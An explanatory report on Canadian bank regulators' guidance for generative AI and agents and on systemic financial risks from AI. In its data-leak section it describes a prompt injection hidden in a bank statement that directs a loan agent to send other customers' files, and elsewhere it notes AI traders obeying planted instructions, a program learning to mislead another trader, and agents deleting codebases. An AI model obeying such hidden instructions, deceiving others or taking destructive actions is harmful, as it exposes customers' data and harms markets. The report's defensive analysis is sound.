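Attackers also have little reason to use the most advanced methods while simple ones work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. A thief who wants money will log in with a stolen password if that is enough. Spies may want to stay hidden for years, in which case a successful intrusion into a bank would cause no recorded loss.

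For now, most groups with the best models are trying to prevent attacks. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the companies that examined PHP reported what they found. Dave Chismon of the NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough. The low losses so far are consistent with his view if criminals are some months behind. If they got a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, that would reproduce one important condition of AISI's tests, and banks would have to supply the defenders that Zero Energy lacked.

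## Rules for banks' own use of AI

Banks and insurers also take on risk from the AI they run themselves. Unlike an outside criminal, these tools are already inside the institution's systems, often with access to customers' records. OSFI deals with them mainly in its July 2026 bulletin on generative and agentic AI, which suggests controls, and in Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027.

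### How widely institutions use AI

In spring 2026, 40.4% of Canadian finance and insurance businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, compared with 19.2% of all businesses, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The finance and insurance figure was 30.6% a year earlier (Statistics Canada, 2025) and 10.9% the year before that (Statistics Canada, 2024).

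In 2024, two-thirds of the finance businesses using AI had chatbots or virtual agents. In 2026, their most common uses were text analysis and large language models, the general-purpose text programs behind tools such as ChatGPT.

These figures are only a rough guide to the institutions OSFI supervises. The survey covers the whole finance and insurance sector, including many small firms that OSFI does not supervise, and it counts a business with one minor AI tool the same as one that uses AI everywhere. At a Montreal conference in September, banking and technology executives said that financial institutions had not yet put AI into most of their systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI finance is here, but scaling hurdles abound* (2026). Michael Pelosi, who runs the Canadian business of the AI company Cohere, said that running a tool for millions of customers is very different from running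 it in a small trial, and much more expensive. A senior director at Royal Bank of Canada also cited security concerns as a reason for the delay.

Executives intend to go further. Recamara's *Canadian financial services steps up GenAI adoption* reports a 2025 survey by the consultancy KPMG Canada, in which more than 90% of financial services leaders considered generative AI critical to their competitive position and 86% were investing in it. KPMG advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in the subject, but its findings fit the official trend. If most of the systems that will use AI don't use it yet, OSFI's advice is well timed, because it is much easier to build controls into a new tool than to add them to one that thousands of employees rely on.

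### A loan agent and its mistakes

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to prepare mortgage applications. The agent reads an applicant's pay slips and bank statements, orders a credit report, checks whether the applicant can afford the payments and drafts a recommendation. If the bank follows OSFI's suggestions, the agent has its own login and can open only the files it is working on. An underwriter, the employee who decides on loans, has to approve each decision. A log records what the agent did, and staff can process applications by hand if the agent stops working.

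The approval matters because generative AI sometimes produces false statements that look as credible as true ones. OSFI warns that this happens particularly when the underlying data is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, as it is in many mortgage files. A person who gets a false answer from a chatbot can notice the mistake before acting on it, but an agent may go straight to the next step.

Say an applicant earns $6,000 a month and received a one-time bonus of $3,000 in the month of the pay slip. The agent records an income of $9,000 a month. The applicant's housing costs would be $3,000 a month, which appears to be 33% of income but is actually 50%. A bank with a limit of 40% should decline the loan, but the agent recommends it. Without an approval point, the agent might also send the applicant an offer and arrange the funds.

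Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step is independent of the others:

chance that a file has no errors = (chance that one step is right)^(number of steps)

If an AI agent takes 20 steps per file and gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 82% of files without an error. Out of 1,000 files, about 182 contain at least one error. An underwriter who catches 90% of those files misses about 18, while one who catches half misses about 91.

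OSFI suggests that institutions treat AI output as an input to a decision, keep a person accountable for high-impact decisions, and document how the output affected the result. It doesn't say how closely that person has to review the output. The gap matters because the underwriter in the example would find nothing wrong with four files out of five and might soon stop reading them carefully. A bank could measure the problem by slipping in test files with known errors and counting how many its underwriters catch.

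### How data leaks out

The simplest way for a bank to leak customer data is for an employee to paste a mortgage file into a public chatbot to get a summary. The file contains most of what a criminal needs to impersonate someone. McCarthy Tétrault notes that the provider of a consumer chatbot may train its models on what users type unless they opt out, and that the security terms tend to be weaker than for business versions. OSFI suggests that institutions ban sensitive data from public or unapproved tools, label data by sensitivity, and monitor what goes into and comes out of their AI systems. The ban will probably work better at a bank that gives its staff an approved tool for the same job.

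An earlier joint report by OSFI and the Financial Consumer Agency had already raised these concerns, according to a summary by the law firm Blakes. It warned that internal AI tools could expose protected information and make institutions more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

An agent can also leak data through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read. An applicant could submit a bank statement that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to attach other customers' files to the agent's reply. People can't see the text, but the agent reads it and may follow it, because language models don't reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from words in a document.

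OSFI suggests testing systems against prompt injection and restricting AI inputs to trusted, approved sources. Restricting inputs suits a tool that answers questions about the bank's own policies, but it does little for the loan agent, which has to read documents from strangers. There, the bank has to rely on limiting the agent's access. If the agent can open only one file at a time and send its work only to the underwriter, the hidden instruction can't reach anyone else's records.

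OSFI wants institutions to log what agents do, but it also lists logs among the places that data leaks from. Without a log, a bank couldn't explain to an applicant or to OSFI what went wrong. However, a log complete enough to reconstruct a loan decision may contain a second copy of the applicant's finances. The bank could record which documents the agent opened and leave out their contents, or it could protect the log as carefully as the applicant's file.

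### Insecure code and quiet changes

Generative AI learned to program partly from flawed code, so it can reproduce the flaws. Suppose a developer asks an AI tool to write the program that fetches loan files for the agent, and the program never checks whether the person or system asking has permission to see them. An intruder who reaches the program can read every mortgage file in the bank by trying one file number after another. Tests that check only whether the program returns the right file won't reveal this flaw.

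OSFI suggests checking AI-generated code for vulnerabilities before putting it into service. McCarthy Tétrault points out that AI can generate so much code that human review becomes spotty. The firm recommends that organisations classify their software projects and decide how much AI each type may use. The danger is greater if an agent can install code as well as write it, because flawed code may be running before anyone reads it. OSFI's answer is to require approval for high-risk actions.

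An AI system's behaviour can also change without any change to its code. A manager who wants to save the underwriters time might change the loan agent's instructions from "flag applicants with irregular income" to "flag applicants with low income". The agent would then stop flagging a well-paid consultant who has had no work for five months. Anyone with access can make such a change in a minute, without knowing how to program.

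OSFI therefore suggests that institutions treat models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets and manage changes to them as they would changes to other software. It also recommends testing AI under normal and stressed conditions, including unusual cases. For the loan agent, the bank could keep a set of difficult applications and rerun them all after every change to the instructions. The advice on managing changes may be the most useful in the bulletin, because banks already have strict procedures for changing software but may not think to apply them to instructions written in English.

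### What an agent can reach

Giving an AI loan agent the mortgage team's shared account is the quickest way to launch it, but the agent can then do everything the team can do. If 400 files change overnight, the log shows only the team's account, so the bank can't tell whether the agent, an employee or an intruder changed them. The bank also can't shut off the agent without locking out the team.

If an agent has its own identity, the bank can trace its actions and shut it off separately. OSFI also suggests giving each agent only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it, with credentials that soon expire. For example, if a bank holds 500,000 mortgage files and its agent has access to all of them, someone who hijacks the agent can copy all 500,000. If the agent works on one file at a time, and its credentials open only that file and expire after 15 minutes, the thief gets one file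 and must hijack the agent again to get another. The theft at Binance, where attackers hijacked the company's own AI tool, is a reason to take this risk seriously.

Checking each of an AI agent's permissions separately isn't enough, because tools that are harmless alone can be harmful together. An agent that can both read loan files and send email, for example, can email a customer's file to a stranger. OSFI calls this risk tool chaining. It suggests that banks list the tools an agent may use, route all its requests through a gateway, and require human approval for sensitive operations. It also recommends reviewing access periodically, since agents tend to accumulate permissions as banks give them more tasks.

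AI agents can do a lot of damage without an attacker. McCarthy Tétrault mentions stories of agents deleting entire codebases or file systems by mistake, and recommends good backups and access limits. For example, an agent allowed only to read loan files couldn't delete them by mistake.

All of these limits make AI agents less useful. A loan agent that has to stop for approval ten times per file saves hardly any work, so the bank will always be tempted to loosen its controls. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, offers a sensible way to decide where to be strict. In a framework for its examiners on AI, which the US administration now calls "Super Intelligence", the OCC says that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology is. By its reasoning, a basic agent that can start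 payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to write internal drafts. The bank could let the loan agent collect documents freely but require approval before it makes an offer.

### Dependence on AI suppliers

A bank that rents the model behind its loan agent can't repair the model when it fails. The supplier might also have an outage, raise its prices or withdraw the model. OSFI suggests that institutions map which critical operations depend on each AI service, rehearse failures, prepare manual fallbacks and assess how easily they could switch to another service. It also suggests telling the board where the dependence is large.

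A documented fallback can still be far too small. Suppose the agent normally prepares 300 files a day and could manage 400, while the remaining staff can prepare 60 by hand. After an outage of five working days, 1,200 files are waiting. Once service returns, the agent can clear only 100 extra files a day, so the bank needs another 12 working days to catch up. By then some buyers will have missed the closing date on their homes. The fallback also gets worse the longer the agent works well, because staff lose practice and the bank has less reason to keep them.

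Changing suppliers takes more than redirecting the agent to a different model. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to repeat its tests before trusting the replacement with real loan applications. The new supplier may also rent the same underlying model as the old one. If that model failed, both products would stop working at the same time.

OSFI suggests that institutions require their suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI, which would reveal such overlaps. Disclosure also matters legally, because a model inside a supplier's product may come with its own terms of use, and McCarthy Tétrault warns that these can leave customers with important gaps in their contractual protection. A large bank can probably insist on disclosure, but a small insurer buying a standard product may have to accept whatever the supplier offers or do without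 the product.

### What Guideline E-23 counts as a model

Most of the controls on the loan agent limit what it can access and do. They don't establish whether its recommendations are good, which is the main subject of Guideline E-23. OSFI released the final guideline on 11 September 2025 to replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall (2026). The new guideline also covers insurers, but OSFI dropped a plan to apply it to pension plans. Companies had asked for three years to prepare, and OSFI gave them nearly 20 months.

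OSFI's *Guideline E-23* defines a model as anything, including AI, that applies theory, statistics or judgement to input data to produce results. A model has three parts, which take in the data, process it and present the result. A bank's credit score and an insurer's estimate of flood claims both fit this definition, and some spreadsheets probably do too.

Companies told OSFI that its definition of a model was too broad. In the covering letter to *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle replied that OSFI had left it broad on purpose. That is reasonable, because a wrong number in a simple formula can cost a bank as much as a mistake by an advanced AI system. But it means large institutions have to find and sort many models, including some that their users have never thought of as models.

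OSFI limits the burden by letting institutions do less for models with negligible risk. An institution should record six basic details for every model it identifies, including who owns the model, who developed it and how risky it is. Models with more than negligible risk also go into a formal inventory, with 11 further details such as approved uses, known limitations, data sources and the date of the next review. The guideline therefore applies to all models regardless of how significant their risk is, as the law firm BLG writes in *OSFI responds to the growing use of AI*, but only those with more than negligible risk need more than the basic record.

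Each institution rates the risk of every model on a scale it designs itself. OSFI expects institutions to consider measurable factors, such as the size of the portfolio a model affects, as well as the model's purpose, complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. The rating depends on the use as much as on the technology, so a bank that uses one language model both to summarise meeting notes and to recommend mortgage decisions could rate the first use as negligible and the second as high.

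The rating measures inherent risk, the risk before any controls, so good logs and backups can't justify a low rating for a bank's loan agent. Human approval is harder to classify because it is a control, but an agent that only makes recommendations also has less autonomy, which is one of OSFI's rating factors. Two banks could reasonably rate the same agent differently. The OCC's framework is clearer because it lets a bank consider the degree of human oversight when classifying the risk.

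### From design to retirement

The rating determines how much work the institution must do on a model over its life. The questions on the right show what OSFI's expectations could mean for the loan agent.

| Stage | What OSFI expects | A question for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A clear purpose, suitable data and documented methods | Do the test files include self-employed applicants? |
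| Review | An independent check that the model is sound and works as intended | Has a team that didn't build the agent tried to find its errors? |
| Approval | A decision by someone with authority, who may accept known weaknesses if there are safeguards | Should the bank limit the agent to salaried applicants at first? |
| Deployment | Tests in the live system and control over changes | Do real pay slips look like the ones in the tests? |
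| Monitoring | Limits that trigger action, and a plan for failure | How often do underwriters overturn the agent's recommendations? |
| Retirement | Notice to everyone involved, and a copy of the old model kept for a set period | Could the bank go back to the old version if the new one fails? |

Monitoring is likely to take the most effort, because a model can perform worse over time even if nobody changes it. If the bank tested its loan agent when most applicants had steady jobs, and many later move to contract work, the agent will have to process more of the pay slips it handles badly. Specialists call this drift. Underwriters might overturn 5% of the agent's recommendations in the first year and 15% in the second. OSFI names excessive overrides as one possible reason to retire a model.

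Independent review can also miss errors. If the agent handles 1% of applications incorrectly, it still has about a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of 300 past applications (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 100,000 applications a year, that error rate means 1,000 applications handled incorrectly. A bank that wants to rule out rarer errors needs a much larger test, which should include the unusual applicants a random sample tends to miss.

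### When the model belongs to a supplier

Many of E-23's duties depend on the institution being able to examine its model. An institution that rents a model from a supplier may not know what data the supplier trained it on or how it works. Companies asked OSFI to lower its expectations for supplier models, but OSFI mostly refused.

If a supplier won't provide enough documentation, Munipalle's letter leaves the institution responsible for getting it. OSFI also declined to relax its development expectations for supplier models in exchange for tougher reviews. A review of a supplier's model should include any other models that feed into it, which could mean asking a supplier about its own supplier. This is consistent with the principle that a bank remains responsible for work it outsources, but it puts the pressure on the bank, which has less information than the supplier and sometimes less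 bargaining power.

BLG warns that many AI suppliers may not yet be able to provide the validation and reports that institutions need, and recommends dealing with this in contracts. Some suppliers will probably improve to avoid losing Canadian banks and insurers as customers. Deeth Williams Wall likewise expects the guideline to affect companies that OSFI doesn't supervise. I expect the effect to be strongest on firms that sell mainly to financial institutions, and weakest on the largest AI developers, because Canadian banks are a small part of their business.

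Supplier updates are a more immediate difficulty. If the supplier replaces the model behind the loan agent, the bank might need six weeks to test the new version. Companies asked for a grace period to check supplier updates after putting them into use. OSFI didn't grant one, but Munipalle's letter allows institutions an exceptions policy under which they can use a model for "limited and specific applications" before they finish validating it. Under such a policy, the bank might let the agent keep sorting documents but suspend its recommendations. It would be better off with a contract that lets it stay on the old version until the tests are done.

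The bank also has to detect when the model has changed. If the supplier doesn't announce updates, the bank can run the same set of applications every night and look for unexpected differences in the results. Some models change continuously as they learn from new data, and OSFI expects institutions to set their own criteria for when such a change is large enough to matter. When a model is retired, the bank can't keep a copy if the model exists only on the supplier's computers.

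Some AI models can't be fully explained by anyone. OSFI's *Backgrounder* on the guideline confirms that OSFI doesn't prohibit any type of model. The amount of explanation OSFI expects depends on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. A bank can learn a good deal about an opaque model by testing it. For example, it could submit the same application twice, changing only the postal code, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the bank knows that the postal code matters, but not why. Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable, since a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. For mortgage decisions, the bank may be safer using a simpler formula to decide and a language model to read the documents.

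### How the bulletin and the guideline compare

| | July 2026 bulletin | Guideline E-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Suggestions that institutions may apply at their discretion | Expectations that OSFI supervises against |
| Timing | Available since 13 July 2026 | In effect from 1 May 2027 |
| Technology | Generative AI and AI agents | All models, with or without AI |
| Main concern | Security, access and keeping services running | Whether results are sound and fit for their purpose |
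| Typical wording | Institutions "can consider" | Institutions "should" |

The loan agent falls under both E-23 and the bulletin. E-23 is stronger and covers far more systems, but a bank could validate the agent's recommendations thoroughly and still run it from a shared account. Until May 2027, the bulletin and the older guidelines on technology, suppliers and resilience are more immediately relevant to a bank that wants to launch an agent.

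In the United States, the OCC says its current principles for model risk apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework for examiners is aimed mostly at those that are. OSFI covers both kinds in one guideline, and Munipalle's letter confirms that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm. The Canadian approach avoids a gap between two sets of guidance, but banks have to adapt methods from credit scoring, where a model gives one number, to systems that can produce almost any text.

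### Whether the bulletin works as a checklist

McCarthy Tétrault reads the bulletin as an "AI-tinted lens" on guidelines that institutions already follow. On this view, an examiner who finds the loan agent using a shared account can object under B-13, which covers access to systems.

In *OSFI's Agentic AI Bulletin Is a Checklist Disguised as Guidance*, FundMore, which sells lending software, accepts that the bulletin creates no legal duty but reads it as a preview of the questions examiners will ask and the answers they want. It then presents several of OSFI's suggestions as rules, writing that shared accounts are "officially out" and manual fallbacks "non-optional", though OSFI wrote neither. FundMore says its own approach fits the bulletin well, so it has a commercial reason to make the bulletin sound demanding.

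OSFI's *Technology Risk Bulletin*, the web page that introduces the series, says that these bulletins "are not regulatory expectations". Their content would also make a poor checklist. OSFI suggests short-lived credentials without saying how short, and "robust oversight" of suppliers without saying what would count as robust. A bank could follow every suggestion while its underwriters approve 400 files a day without reading them. The record-keeping appendix to E-23 is much closer to a checklist, because an examiner can check whether a bank has recorded each of the 17 details it lists.

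FundMore is probably right about the questions, though. OSFI links each group of suggestions to existing guidelines, so an examiner can easily turn them into requests for evidence. FundMore advises banks to pick one AI system and write down its owner, identity, tools, data and fallback, and the point where a person must give approval. This would prepare a bank well for such requests. Unlike the OCC's framework, which is openly written for examiners, OSFI's bulletin is addressed to institutions, so outsiders can only guess how closely Canadian examiners follow it.

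Routledge's remarks in October suggest that the bulletin has limits even as an informal checklist. According to Chouiekh, he said a possible AI safety code would go beyond OSFI's earlier advisory reports on AI. If OSFI thought institutions already treated its suggestions as rules, it would have less reason to consider minimum standards.

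## How AI could spread stress through the financial system

A bank could follow all of OSFI's suggestions about its own AI and still be harmed by AI that others use. Investors' trading programs might all sell at once, AI agents might all move customers' money at once, or borrowers might lose their jobs to automation. These things could happen even if nobody attacks a bank, and each investor, customer or employer may be acting sensibly.

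OSFI and its partners discussed these dangers in 2025 at the second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence, known as FIFAI II.

### The forum and its AGILE framework

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation that works with the financial industry, ran four workshops between May and November 2025. OSFI, the Department of Finance, the Bank of Canada, FINTRAC and the Financial Consumer Agency co-sponsored them in varying combinations. The workshops covered security, financial crime, financial stability and consumer protection, and drew more than 170 people from banks, insurers, universities, consumer groups and government. OSFI published the final report, *FIFAI II*, on its website on 23 March 2026.

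The forum gathered expert opinion and did not measure anything. According to a disclaimer at the top of the final report, it reflects the views of individual participants and is not regulatory guidance. OSFI's *FIFAI II* report on the third workshop, held on 29 October 2025 with over 50 experts, includes a poll on what contributes most to systemic risk, in which participants could pick two answers. Autonomous AI that influences markets came first with 44%, ahead of dependence on a few suppliers (32%) and AI-driven shocks to the economy (28%). If 50 people voted, only eight votes separated autonomous AI from economic shocks. Many participants work with these systems, so their judgement is useful, but a poll can't establish how likely any of these events is.

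The first forum, which began in 2022, produced principles for AI inside an institution. FIFAI II added a framework called AGILE, for Awareness, Guardrails, Innovation, Learning and Ecosystem Resiliency.

| Part of AGILE | Examples of what participants proposed |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Run stress tests that include AI-driven job losses and markets with no buyers |
| Guardrails | Keep people in charge of high-impact decisions |
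| Innovation | Adopt AI boldly, including for defence, and try risky uses in a test environment first |
| Learning | Train directors, staff and customers |
| Ecosystem Resiliency | Share information about threats and set common standards for critical suppliers |

An institution can do most of this alone, which limits how much AGILE can do about problems that arise between institutions. A bank can test whether it would survive a sudden fall in share prices, but only someone with data from the bank and its rivals could check whether their trading models are similar. Participants repeatedly said "the biggest risk is not doing enough". That advice is awkward here because AI's effects on the whole system matter more as more firms adopt it.

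### Trading models that react alike

Suppose many funds use AI to read the news and decide what to trade, and a report appears that a large bank has hidden its losses. Models trained on similar data respond to the report similarly and sell the bank's shares within seconds. The price drops and cautious buyers withdraw. The falling price then triggers more selling by the models, and investors who traded with borrowed money have to sell too. Workshop participants thought shares and exchange-traded derivatives, such as futures, were the most vulnerable. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in February 2025 that generative AI could cause herding and amplify volatility, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

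Similarity is dangerous because of how mistakes add up. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trader's orders into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If N traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

As more traders join, their unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out, but the mistakes they share don't. For example, if 100 traders make unrelated mistakes in their orders, each with a standard deviation of $10 million, the standard deviation of the total is $100 million. If the correlation between any two traders' mistakes is 0.5, it is about $710 million.

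Ross and colleagues found a correlation close to 0.5 when they gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. More capable models had more similar remainders, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. If this result holds up, buying AI from several suppliers protects the market less than one might hope. But the seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

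Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. In a second version, every AI trader received eight comments per round saying the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times what it was with only random traders. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the models obeyed planted instructions, which a careful trading firm would try to filter out.

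False information could also come from a trading program. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes an experiment in which one program controlled posts on a simulated social network. It learned to mislead a trader that followed market sentiment, raising its own profit by about 50%. A speaker at the FIFAI II workshop warned against relying on rules about intent in such cases, because a program can exploit a loophole in its objective without anyone planning it.

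Research at the Federal Reserve seems to point the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to trade. Economists call it an information cascade when traders ignore their own hints and go by others' trades.

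| | AI models | Finance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on private information | 61–97% | 46–51% |
| Decisions in an information cascade | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the AI models did ignore their hints, they traded against the crowd. They were more willing to follow it after Hansen and Lee told them how to maximise profit, but were still reluctant. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

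The two studies are compatible because Hansen and Lee tested whether AI traders copy each other, while Ross and colleagues tested whether they think alike. Traders that don't copy each other will still sell together if they all misread the same report. One variation of Hansen and Lee's experiment shows how this could happen. When they used "red" for a good signal and "green" for a bad one, the models made very few rational decisions, apparently because they had absorbed the usual human meaning of the colours.

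Other experiments also disagree about whether AI calms markets. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues found that AI traders did not reliably reproduce the large price bubbles that human traders create in the laboratory, but that their strategies varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders expect past price movements to continue, much as human investors do. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a simulation with six traders and 50 periods, frontier models that normally traded on an asset's underlying value began to follow trends when the other traders did. A model that is safe in a calm market might therefore join a panic that others start.

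All of this evidence comes from laboratories. The survey found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' AI agents in a live market, so nobody knows how often AI causes real trading models to move together.

### AI agents that move deposits

A company treasurer may leave $50 million in an account that pays little interest because moving it takes time and approval. An AI agent can compare banks all day and move the money in minutes. If it reads a rumour that the bank is in trouble, its safest choice is to withdraw the money before checking the facts, since moving it costs almost nothing and leaving it there could cost millions. Other companies' agents may react to the rumour in the same way. The bank then has to sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss, which weakens it and makes the rumour more accurate. FIFAI II participants warned about both AI treasury agents and AI-generated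 falsehoods about a bank's solvency.

Depositors can already withdraw money very quickly without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

Regulators use the liquidity coverage ratio to check that a bank can survive a month of heavy withdrawals:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ expected net outflows over 30 days

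Liquid assets are cash and securities that a bank can sell easily, and the ratio should normally be at least 100%. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $6 billion of liquid assets, and expects no money to come in. If it has to plan for customers withdrawing 5% of deposits, its ratio is 6 ÷ 5, or 120%. If it has to plan for 10%, its ratio is 60%, and it is $4 billion short. A real bank can subtract money it expects to receive from the outflows it plans for, up to 75% of those outflows.

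In practice there is no single outflow rate. OSFI's consultation draft of its 2026 liquidity guideline sets different rates for different deposits, including these:

| Type of deposit | Share assumed to leave in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Insured household deposits with a stable customer relationship | 3% |
| Uninsured household deposits | 10% |
| Household demand deposits that an unaffiliated third party manages directly | 40% |
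| Deposits that companies need for payroll and similar services | 25% |
| Other company deposits, fully insured | 20% |
| Other company deposits, not fully insured | 40% |

The final guideline took effect on 1 May 2026, and OSFI mentioned no changes to these rates in its summary of the revisions. The bank in the example would have a 5% outflow rate if it held $80 billion of stable insured deposits, $18 billion of uninsured household deposits and $2 billion of uninsured company deposits that weren't needed for payroll. A bank with more business customers has to plan for much larger outflows.

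The 40% rate for third parties could end up applying to deposits managed by AI agents. OSFI defines an unaffiliated third party as an outside entity that acts for the client and can, for instance, influence where the money goes. A technology company whose agent moves people's savings might fit that description, although OSFI probably had brokers and investment platforms in mind. If such agents managed $13.5 billion of the example bank's insured deposits, the expected outflow on that money would rise from about $0.4 billion to $5.4 billion. Even without any withdrawals, the bank's total expected outflows would double to $10 billion, and its ratio would fall from 120% to 60%.

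The bank might not know which customers use AI agents, and a customer who runs the software at home may not count as using a third party. OSFI could settle this in the next version of the guideline, which it expects to finish in February 2027, according to Mondaq.

Experiments suggest that AI depositors can bring down a bank that would otherwise survive. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors who decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank paid them from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, and it could survive if enough depositors stayed. Seven AI models each played the depositors in five runs, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 (77%).

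Results varied widely between models. The bank survived all five runs when a DeepSeek model played every depositor and failed all five with each of four other models, including both GPT models and Claude Sonnet. A bank's safety might therefore depend on which agent most of its customers use. Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was a real possibility, so 77% is not an estimate for real banks. They also did not compare the models with human depositors, who might have done just as badly.

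*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists including staff of the German central bank and the European Central Bank, reports less alarming results. The economists had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund early. When the fund might default, simple algorithms that learn by trial and error withdrew too often, because they learned from a few losses not to stay. Language models reasoned about the expected return and mostly behaved as theory predicts. When theory allowed for either everyone withdrawing or no one withdrawing, the language models made different predictions about what others would do, and only some withdrew.

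The difference may come from timing. In Fu and colleagues' study, depositors watched the bank weaken round after round, while the language models in Anand and colleagues' study decided without seeing others leave first. A real run is more like Fu and colleagues' setup, since depositors see news about earlier withdrawals.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, used a language model to simulate human depositors who read each other's posts. More connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. Trouble also spread much more easily between banks once the information spillover rate passed about 0.10 on the model's scale. The study simulated people on social media, but AI agents that all watch the same feeds could be connected even more closely.

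### Job losses that become loan losses

If AI replaces workers, some of them will fall behind on their loans. Businesses can fail too, if AI makes their products obsolete or puts their customers out of work. Some workshop participants considered this the most likely source of an AI shock to the whole system. It would unfold over months or years, which would give banks time to prepare but also make it easy to ignore.

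Lenders lose more from the borrowers AI harms than they gain from those it helps, because a borrower who gets a large raise still pays the same interest. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, 1% of borrowers default each year, and the bank loses 30% of each defaulted loan, for an annual loss of $300 million. If AI raises the default rate to 6% for a tenth of borrowers and lowers it to 0.5% for another tenth, the annual loss rises to $435 million. Participants called an economy in which some people gain while others lose "K-shaped," after the letter's rising and falling arms.

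The final report cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and research by the bank Citi finding that 54% of finance jobs face potential displacement. A job that AI affects may survive and even pay better, and "potential" displacement may never happen. The report gives no date for either figure, so a bank can't put them into a forecast of loan losses.

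On the positive side, the report projects that AI will add $298 billion to Canada's GDP between 2025 and 2035, along with 41,500 jobs a year. Both figures match a Deloitte Canada study for the Vector Institute, summarized in the institute's *New study reveals AI’s $100B economic impact across Canada* (2025). The Vector Institute is an AI research institute that promotes the use of AI and receives funding from governments and industry. Deloitte modelled the whole economy, making assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how much more productive it makes them. The $298 billion is a cumulative total that averages about $27 billion a year, a little under 1% of Canada's current GDP.

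The federal government was more optimistic in June 2026. It expected its AI strategy to help create 250,000 jobs and raise GDP by 3%, or nearly $200 billion, according to The Star's *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (2026). At Deloitte's rate, creating that many jobs would take about six years. Since 3% of Canada's current GDP is only about $100 billion, the $200 billion figure presumably covers more than one year.

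Even if these projections are right, they are a poor guide to loan losses, because 41,500 is a net figure. The economy could gain 241,500 jobs and lose 200,000, and the people who lost their jobs would still have mortgages to pay. Finance alone employs almost 850,000 Canadians. If 5% of them lost their jobs in one year, about 42,500 people would be out of work, many of them probably in Toronto, where homeowners are already under the most strain.

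The Bank of Canada's stress test in May suggests that the large banks could absorb the losses from a severe recession. But workers who lose their jobs to AI may not find similar ones, the way workers usually do after a recession. A long period of moderately high unemployment could hurt lenders in ways that a severe-recession test doesn't capture. The forum's advice to add AI scenarios to stress tests is therefore sensible, although it listed this as a short- to medium-term priority, not an immediate one.

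### What could limit the damage

Some workshop participants doubted that AI would cause herding, pointing out that Canadian institutions have built their own trading models and already have trading limits. Institutions also have different goals, so a pension fund may buy when a hedge fund has to sell. Ross and colleagues found that models from different developers behaved similarly, but they gave every model the same scenarios. A firm's own data and instructions would probably make its model less like the others.

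Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped briefly wipe out nearly $1 trillion in US share value. A halt gives people time to check whether the news behind a fall is true.

Deposits have no good equivalent, because a bank that stopped withdrawals would confirm its customers' fears. It can instead persuade customers to commit their money in advance, which worked well in Fu and colleagues' simulation. The bank failed in 46% of trials when it could pay depositors who promised to stay, 29% when it asked for the promise without paying, and 26% when depositors could organise themselves. Ordinary term deposits also commit customers' money in advance, and OSFI assumes no outflow from household deposits that customers can't withdraw within 30 days.

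Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to join a bank run. Rajan and Ruaño's simulation predicted much higher withdrawals among uninsured depositors, which fits the usual view that insured customers tend to stay. Insurance protects less well against withdrawals by treasury agents, since companies often hold far more than the insured limit. It also doesn't stop an agent from moving insured savings to a bank that pays slightly more interest, and may even encourage this, because the money is equally safe at both banks. The Bank of Canada can lend to a sound bank that runs short of cash, but a run that takes hours leaves little time to arrange a loan.

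Slow adoption limits the risk for now. Canadian executives said in September that most of their systems didn't yet use AI, and agents that control company deposits are presumably even rarer. OSFI could use this time to ask banks what share of their deposits these agents manage.

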